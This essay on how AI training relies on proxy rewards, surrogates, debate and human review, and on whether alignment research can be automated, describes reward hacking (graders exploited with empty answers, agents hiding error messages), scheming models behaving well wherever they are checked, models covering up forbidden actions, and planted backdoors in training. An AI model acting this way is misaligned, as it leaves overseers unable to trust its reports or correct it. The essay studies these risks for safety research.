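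Rewards could range from −6 to 6. With the fixed predictor, the gap between predicted and real reward rose sharply after step 64 and reached about 2.0 at step 96. With the recalibrated predictor, the gap was 0.85 at step 96 and fell to 0.17 at step 128, after the fourth set of results. Ranking matters even more, because training compares proposals with one another. The fixed predictor ordered 72 percent of pairs correctly at step 16. By step 128 it ordered only 37 percent correctly, which is worse than chance, while the recalibrated predictor ordered 61 percent correctly.

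One change to the training of a model called NanoChat shows how the gap grew. The initial records didn't cover this change, and the predictor gave it a reward of about +1, but its real value was about −1.5. With the fixed predictor, the share of NanoChat proposals that included the change rose from 30 to 79 percent by step 64. In the other run, the first round of tests included seven proposals with the change, and five of them made the model worse. The predictor then rated the change at −1.66, and the share of proposals that included it fell to 8 percent.

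Testing the top-rated proposals led to an average gain of 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte (a measure of how well a model predicts text) on new tasks, compared with 10.8 for testing the same number at random. Random testing took longer to reveal the NanoChat error. It also included one lucky success, a change to OLMo models that worked in its only test. The predictor then began to rate this change highly, and it eventually made up 53 percent of the proposals for new OLMo tasks, where it made results worse on average.

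Random audits are still useful because they let developers estimate how often a predictor is wrong. Testing the ideas it rates highest finds overestimates before training can reinforce them, but testing only those ideas misses good ones that the predictor underrates, which is another form of the selective-labels problem. A developer with enough resources should do both.

Much of the average gain came from one family of models, and for NanoChat even the recalibrated policy's proposals made results slightly worse on average. The most important limit is that each real experiment took less than two hours on average, so its result could arrive during training.

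### Short-term measures of long-term effects

Economists and medical researchers often need to judge a treatment years before its full effect appears. A surrogate is an early measure that stands in for the later outcome. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several such measures into one prediction. They start with past cases for which both the early measures S and the final outcome Y are known:

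index(S) = average Y among past cases with early measures S

They then apply the index to a new experiment that has only early measures so far:

estimated long-term effect = average index with treatment − average index without it

Athey and colleagues tried this on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of follow-up. Employment in the first year and a half was enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over all nine years, with standard errors 35 percent smaller.

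The key assumption is that the treatment affects the outcome only through the early measures. Once those measures are known, knowing whether a case received the treatment should not improve the prediction of its outcome. The relationship between the early measures and the outcome must also be the same in the new experiment as in the past cases.

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new coding agent writes programs that run for two years without a major failure. In its records, 90 percent of programs with a fault-free first month lasted two years, as did 50 percent of the others. The old agent's programs have a fault-free first month 60 percent of the time, and the new agent's 80 percent of the time. The index gives

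old agent: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74

new agent: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

The new agent looks 8 points better. But suppose some of its programs show no faults in the first months only because the agent wrote code that hides error messages, so that just 75 percent of its fault-free programs last. The true figure is then 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.70, 4 points worse than the old agent's. Hiding errors lowers the new agent's true figure by 12 points, and the early measure doesn't detect any of that drop.

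In medicine, relying on a surrogate, a measure that stands in for the outcome, has led to deaths. Patients who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular heartbeats. Echt and colleagues reported a large trial of two such drugs in 1991. Over about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients who took the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. The drugs more than doubled the death rate even though they suppressed the irregular heartbeats.

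Surrogates are even riskier as training rewards. A medical trial tests one treatment, which researchers chose for reasons other than its effect on the surrogate. Training tries thousands of behaviours and keeps those that raise the surrogate most, including any that don't improve the outcome. A surrogate that was reliable for comparing two finished agents may therefore become unreliable once developers train an agent on it.

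### Debate between AI systems

A judge who can't check an answer may still be able to judge an argument about it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a scheme in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a less knowledgeable judge picks the winner. The scheme depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. In a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, people answering questions about a story they couldn't read were right 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent without help.

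Later results are less encouraging. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) estimated how often a weaker overseer would succeed against a stronger system. With a gap of 400 Elo points, which would give the stronger of two chess players an expected score of about 91 percent, the overseer succeeded about 52 percent of the time in debate and less than 14 percent of the time in three other oversight games.

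Simpler versions of debate have not clearly helped people catch an AI's mistakes. Jain and colleagues showed fact-checkers opposing cases, and Xu and colleagues tested rival explanations. The two sides could not answer each other in either study, so neither was a full test of debate.

In theory, a dishonest debater can also build an argument so long that an honest opponent can't find the flaw in it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) designed a form of debate that avoids this problem, provided that small errors in judging the individual claims don't change the conclusion. Finding out whether real arguments meet that condition requires debates on questions with known answers.

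### How often to check a substitute

The training experiments give a rough idea of how quickly a substitute can fail if nobody checks it:

| Substitute | What happened | When |
|---|---|---|
| Step grader (*Unsupervised Process Reward Models*) | Empty or very short answers | About step 30 |
| Step grader (Tiwari and colleagues) | One empty sentence, 0% accuracy | Within 100 steps |
| Fixed outcome predictor (Lin and colleagues) | Rewards about 2.0 too high | By step 96 |
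| Majority vote (*ScalePRM*) | Identical wrong answers | After 150 steps |
| Majority vote, most stable settings (He and colleagues) | Collapse | About step 1,000 |

Steps differ in size from one study to another, so the table doesn't provide a timetable. It does suggest that developers should schedule checks by how much the policy has changed, not by the calendar. A monthly review comes too late if the substitute fails in an afternoon of training. Lin and colleagues checked every 24 to 32 steps, and over one stretch of training, 69 real results were enough to guide the rewards for more than 14,000 proposals. Developers have less time to catch an error that is easier to exploit. When Egashira and colleagues planted a severe error in a verifier, they needed a perfect verifier at every second step.

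Each check can be fairly small. In the majority-vote run described earlier, reward accuracy fell from 80 to 48 percent, and the reward itself did not reveal this. By the earlier formula for comparing two success rates, about 31 independent answers with known outcomes at each point are enough to detect that fall.

The check also has to use different assumptions from the substitute. In their survey of long tasks, Chen and colleagues warn that developers may train and evaluate agents using the same assumptions about what counts as progress. If both the reward and the test score tidy intermediate steps highly, a policy that has learned to produce tidy but useless steps will pass.

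Surrogates for long-term outcomes are the hardest to check, because confirming one takes as long as waiting for the outcome. If a company finds after two years that software with no faults in its first months tends to last, it has confirmed this only for the agents it was using two years ago. A new agent might achieve fault-free first months in a different way, so the company should keep following some of its programs for the full two years.

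## Work that no early outcome can check, including safety research

A company can wait two years to learn whether its early measures of software quality were right, but some work has to be acted on before anyone can see its outcome. A plan for controlling AI systems far more capable than today's is one example, because its real test comes only when those systems exist. Developers can't reward a model for getting such a plan right, but they can train it on tasks with checkable answers and hope that the skill carries over.

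### How far skill carries over

Some of AI's most striking results in 2026 came where a computer could check the work. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, and it included a computer-checked proof. In October, Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that dozens of agents, directed by its staff, had produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages. The work took 24 days and exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. A proof checker compares every step with fixed rules, so a proof with a gap fails however elegant it is. People still have to check the formal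 statement, but it is usually far shorter than the proof.

These results can't show whether skill transfers to work that can't be checked, because a checker was available to catch mistakes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose correctness is harder to verify.

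Better evidence of transfer comes from the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and counts how often people judge the result at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This is a very large improvement in work that has no answer key. It doesn't prove that skill carried over from mathematics and code, because developers may also have trained the models on similar projects graded by people or other models. Although a program can't easily score a freelance project, a person can usually judge it soon after opening the file.

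METR tests AI models both on tasks with checkable answers and on tasks that are hard to score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measure a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's largely software tasks, the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, and public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. In one of these, models design new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers judge the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers found none of the designs useful, but they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with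 "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In June, METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that every public model METR had previously tested had failed. On a more open-ended research task, however, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information to prioritise. This weakness suggests why judgment might lag. When a model is trained with a verifier, the developer has already chosen the measure of success, so the model gets little practice in choosing one.

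Companies' own records also show a gap between tests and ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of the length of task that models complete with 80 percent success to figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam is a commentator arguing against forecasts of imminent superintelligence. Workplace tasks also differ from benchmarks in many ways besides being harder to check, such as often having vague instructions and depending on unwritten knowledge. The gap is therefore a reason not to assume that skill on checkable tasks transfers fully to work that is harder to check, but it doesn't measure how much checkability matters.

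Overall, the evidence suggests that skill improves even on work that programs can't score, though less reliably than on work they can. The evidence is much weaker for work that people can't score either.

### Better work without better reviewers

When people give an AI's work higher marks, the work may be better, but the reviewers may be no better at telling good from bad. Suppose reviewers approve 90 percent of an AI's sound research plans and 60 percent of its unsound ones. Their J is 0.3, whatever the share of plans that are sound. A new model might then write better plans, and its remaining mistakes might also become more convincing:

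| | Sound plans | Unsound plans approved | All plans approved | Approved plans that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 60% | 72% | 50% |
| New model, equally obvious mistakes | 80% | 60% | 84% | 86% |
| New model, more convincing mistakes | 80% | 90% | 90% | 80% |

The approval rate is highest in the last row, where review has become useless. Eighty percent of the approved plans are sound, the same share the company would get by accepting every plan unread. That might be excellent for product designs, but when the plans are meant to prevent a disaster, the company needs to know which ones are unsound.

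A benchmark can also make review look easier than it is in practice. Raters on the Remote Labor Index can compare AI work with a professional's version, which nobody has for a new research question. METR's tests of philosophical arguments use a dataset of rated conceptual arguments, described in its evaluation of Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). A model that matched people's ratings perfectly would share any mistakes the raters had in common. People often misjudge AI work even when a correct answer exists, so there is little reason to assume they do better when there isn't one.

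### Safety research that experiments can check

Safety research may be the hardest case. Much of it is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Developers want AI to do a large share of this research because AI already speeds up work on making systems more capable. If safety depended only on a small number of people, they might run out of time.

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), argues that how easily people can delegate research to AI depends on how they can evaluate it. The essay compares fields by the methods available:

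| How people judge the work | Examples | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing whether a number improves | A model's error in predicting text, or its rate of reward hacking | Easiest to judge |
| Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Physics, biology, most experiments on AI models | Clear progress and wide agreement among experts |
| Thinking and arguing | Philosophy, forecasts about the distant future, many theories of how AI could go wrong | Persistent disagreement |

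Carlsmith calls work in the last row conceptual research. The label depends on which tests are available when someone has to judge the work, not on how much thought it took. Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count as conceptual research, though it was a great conceptual advance, because people could check its mathematics and predictions. Work can also change category. Some claims about deceptive AI were purely theoretical until researchers had models capable enough to test them on.

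Experiments on AI models have advantages over those in most sciences. Researchers can rerun a model under slightly different conditions, look inside it and get results at the speed of a computer. Carlsmith is therefore fairly optimistic about delegating this work, and argues that AI systems could then run large numbers of experiments on how to judge conceptual work. For example, researchers could leave recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other specialties, who can't judge string theory well themselves, can use the model to reproduce those results. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether people find more of them with AI help.

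Another proposal is to study how models generalise from easy problems to hard ones. If researchers can evaluate physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. Good results are some evidence that the model's answers at level 3 are also good, provided the step from 2 to 3 resembles the step from 1 to 2. In Hogarth's terms, level 3 is the target setting, and nobody can tell directly whether it matches the settings in which the researchers learned to trust the model.

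This evidence could fail badly if a model is scheming, meaning that it deliberately misleads people to gain power, because such a model could behave well at every level that people can check. Carlsmith considers scheming a serious obstacle and treats it separately, so the optimistic part of the argument applies mainly to models that are not scheming.

Some conceptual work would remain even then. To use a powerful system responsibly, a developer needs a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough to use. Experiments can supply much of the evidence, but somebody still has to judge whether the results show that the system is safe enough. Carlsmith hopes only that people can build an AI able to do safety research as well as top human experts without first needing major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

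### When trial and error fails

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, is much more pessimistic about learning from experiments. Engineers in most fields try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth argues that if this is enough to make AI safe, people will probably survive anyway, because companies already fix problems they and their customers notice. He concludes that safety researchers should concentrate on cases where trial and error fails.

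Attempts to fix problems can hide them instead. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers remove the messages, and the software keeps failing silently. RLHF creates a similar incentive whenever raters miss a problem.

People may also not know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator to power a house. The design works, and its owner shares it online without asking whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Testing it as a generator would not have shown whether it could. Asking the AI for a list of dangers helps only if people can evaluate the answer. A medieval lord who had never seen gunpowder would struggle to decide whether to believe an adviser who said it would explode or one who said it was harmless. The lord could test the powder, but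 only by following a dangerous procedure that he didn't understand.

Critics reply that Wentworth draws too sharp a line between cases where trial and error works and cases where it fails. RLHF fixes some problems and hides others, so more research on it could determine whether moderately difficult cases turn out well. Wentworth thinks such cases are too rare to matter and puts the chance that trial and error will fail for human-level AI close to 1. The examples are good evidence that testing can miss a serious danger, but they don't justify near certainty that it will. The argument for concentrating on the worst cases also depends on moderately difficult ones being rare, which the examples don't show.

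The argument is stronger when the first failure is irreversible. If each attempt to fix a problem has an independent 30 percent chance of working, ten attempts give about a 97 percent chance of success, while a single attempt at the same problem gives only 30 percent. A deadline has a similar effect because it limits the number of attempts, even if no failure is irreversible.

### Claims that are unsafe to test

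A note from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, describes a related problem as a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Testing a drug on cells in a dish is safe but may not reveal what it does to patients. Giving it to patients is much more informative, but a bad drug can kill them.

Research on AI capabilities can often be tested fairly directly and safely. A company can train an AI to trade with pretend money, then with real money, and then to increase the value of a whole business. The risk rises at each stage, but even a careless company could probably learn from several failures. People may not know at first whether an idea for improving AI is good, but it eventually leads to better or worse benchmark scores. By contrast, safety researchers can't release a superintelligent system with the wrong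 goals and correct it after the catastrophe. Rewarding research that looks good to human evaluators would be safe to try, but it brings back the problems of training on approval.

This problem is more serious for some claims than for others. Researchers can safely test whether a monitor catches sabotage by current models by instructing a model to attempt it in a simulated workplace. They have no safe and direct way to test whether a training method would keep a far more capable system honest once it had a real chance to seize control. Much of safety research lies between these extremes, and its value depends on how well findings about today's models apply to later ones. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, a method that will eventually fail may first fail in a milder way. Researchers might not get that warning if capabilities jump suddenly, or if a model behaves differently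 once it could get away with misbehaving.

Tests are also better at refuting claims of safety than at confirming them. One clear case of a model sabotaging its developers would refute the claim that it never does so, but a thousand clean tests would not rule out a rare failure or one that the tests couldn't trigger. AI systems could therefore be very useful for finding evidence of danger, even if nobody could trust them to certify that a system is safe.

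The people who decide whether to go ahead may not be able to follow the argument. A reader of the note compares them to the American army officers who had to take physicists' word that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. The physicists could calculate the answer from well-tested laws, but safety researchers have no comparably tested theory of how an AI system's behaviour changes as it becomes more capable.

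### Whether research is easier to judge than to produce

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, made the main case for optimism in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He argued that if judging research is easier than producing it, people can let AI systems do most of the research and spend their time evaluating it. They can also use AI help to evaluate harder work than they could judge alone. In an experiment Leike cites, a model's critiques helped people find 50 percent more flaws than they found unassisted.

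Judging is easier than producing in many areas. Spectators who could never play professional football can see who is winning, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build. Leike also points to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, where a paper typically takes over 1,000 hours to write and four reviewers spend a total of about 12 hours on it. Separate committees still agree 77 percent of the time on whether to accept a paper.

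That figure is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5 percent of the time, mostly by rejecting the same papers. Real committees do better than chance, so reviewers do pick up on something. But their agreement doesn't show that the accepted papers are correct, because a flaw that no reviewer would notice in 12 hours doesn't lower it.

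Most of the everyday examples also come with prompt feedback. The football match has a scoreboard, and a phone's owner soon learns how long the battery lasts. But Leike also notes that shoppers can't easily tell whether nutritional supplements work, and that the market is full of poor ones. He acknowledges that evaluation may lose much of its advantage without feedback from the real world. If reviewers can't safely run code because it might contain an attack, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the hidden flaw. Deliberate deception makes evaluation harder still. An AI could plant a weakness in another model by controlling only the random numbers used to train it, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it.

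Leike's best argument is that people already have to judge safety research by other people. If evaluating research were no easier than producing it, someone who solved the alignment problem couldn't convince anybody else, and every developer would have to solve it again. Carlsmith replies that reviewers of human research usually have good reason to think a colleague was trying to get the right answer, which makes a careful-looking paper more trustworthy. The same paper is less trustworthy if it comes from a model whose training rewarded it for looking careful. Reviewers may therefore need better evidence about a model's training and motives before they can judge its work as well as they judge a colleague's.

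So Leike's principle gives good reason to delegate research that reviewers can test, but a weaker reason when they can only read it.

### Whether commercial pressure will help

Companies have strong reasons to solve some of these problems even if they don't care about safety. They want AI to design products, plan business strategies and find cures for cancer, and the results of such work can be slow to arrive and hard to interpret. Carlsmith argues that companies' efforts to evaluate this work should produce methods that also help with safety research. By the time AI can do biology as well as top human scientists, people should have learned a good deal about how to judge experimental science done by AI.

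This has limits, as Carlsmith recognises. A company may automate AI research long before it automates biology, in which case the evaluation methods could arrive too late. The consequences of mistakes also differ. A bug in a training run wastes money, and the company tries again, while a mistake in a safety case might allow a disaster.

Wentworth partly agrees about the commercial pressure, because ordinary science needs a lot of conceptual thinking. For example, some sources report that certain chemical signals in the brain are reabsorbed in about 1 millisecond, and others report about 10. Wentworth believes the shorter figure is the time the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between nerve cells. Repeating both experiments would only confirm both numbers, so someone has to notice that one of them isn't a reabsorption time. Companies will pay for AI that can do this.

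Wentworth objects that people can't easily verify that an AI has acquired this skill. A researcher can usually check an AI's claim that an analysis is missing an important idea, but can't confirm a claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith replies that companies face the same problem when they ask an AI for a better model design, so this difficulty doesn't show that safety research is harder to automate than other research.

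The reply is right about the difficulty, but an omission matters more in a safety case. A company that overlooks a better design still has a working product, whereas a safety case that omits one way the system could escape control may be worthless. Researchers could partly measure the problem by removing an important point from a finished analysis and asking the AI what is missing. This would show how often the AI notices known omissions, but not how often it notices points that nobody has thought of.

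Commercial pressure also works best when customers eventually learn how good a product was. Plenty of competition in the supplement market hasn't eliminated bad products, because buyers can't tell them from good ones. Companies will therefore probably get good at evaluating AI work whose failures become visible within a few years. They have much less reason to pay for methods of finding failures that would appear only in far more powerful systems.

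### Choosing research that pays off sooner

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by choosing work they can check against real outcomes sooner. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, has moved in this direction. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team used to focus on fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into components and describing how those interact. Over the past year it has turned towards work that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

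One reason is that developers need the results now. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so overseers who read its written reasoning may miss more. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking". The other reason is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text has been easier. Anthropic already uses such tools in some of its monitors, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

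Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how the team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it can measure progress by experiment.

The main gain from shorter projects is more chances to learn. In six years, a team can finish four 18-month projects, using the results of each to choose the next, while a six-year project gives one result at the end. Daily use also exposes a monitor to behaviour its designers didn't anticipate, and investigators can sometimes confirm whether its warnings were right. Research that takes ten years might also finish too late to help if much more capable systems are only a few years away.

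But a quick payoff is a proxy for whether later, more powerful systems are safe. A monitor can perform well on today's misbehaviour and miss a kind that only a more capable model could attempt. Fully understanding a model might reveal such a risk before the model acted on it, which is why that older goal was attractive despite slow progress. Choosing projects by their results within 18 months would tend to eliminate such work whether or not it was on the right track. The danger is greater when leading teams change direction together, because fewer people are left to notice a shared mistake.

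Anthropic's team is keeping some basic research on how models think and how their training generalises, which reduces this risk. Long projects can also produce early evidence if researchers make predictions and test them along the way. A team trying to understand a model completely could predict how the model will behave after a particular component is altered, then alter it and check. If the predictions kept failing, the team would have a reason to stop well before the ten years were up. If many surprising predictions came true, it would have a reason to continue even if the work had not yet produced a useful tool.
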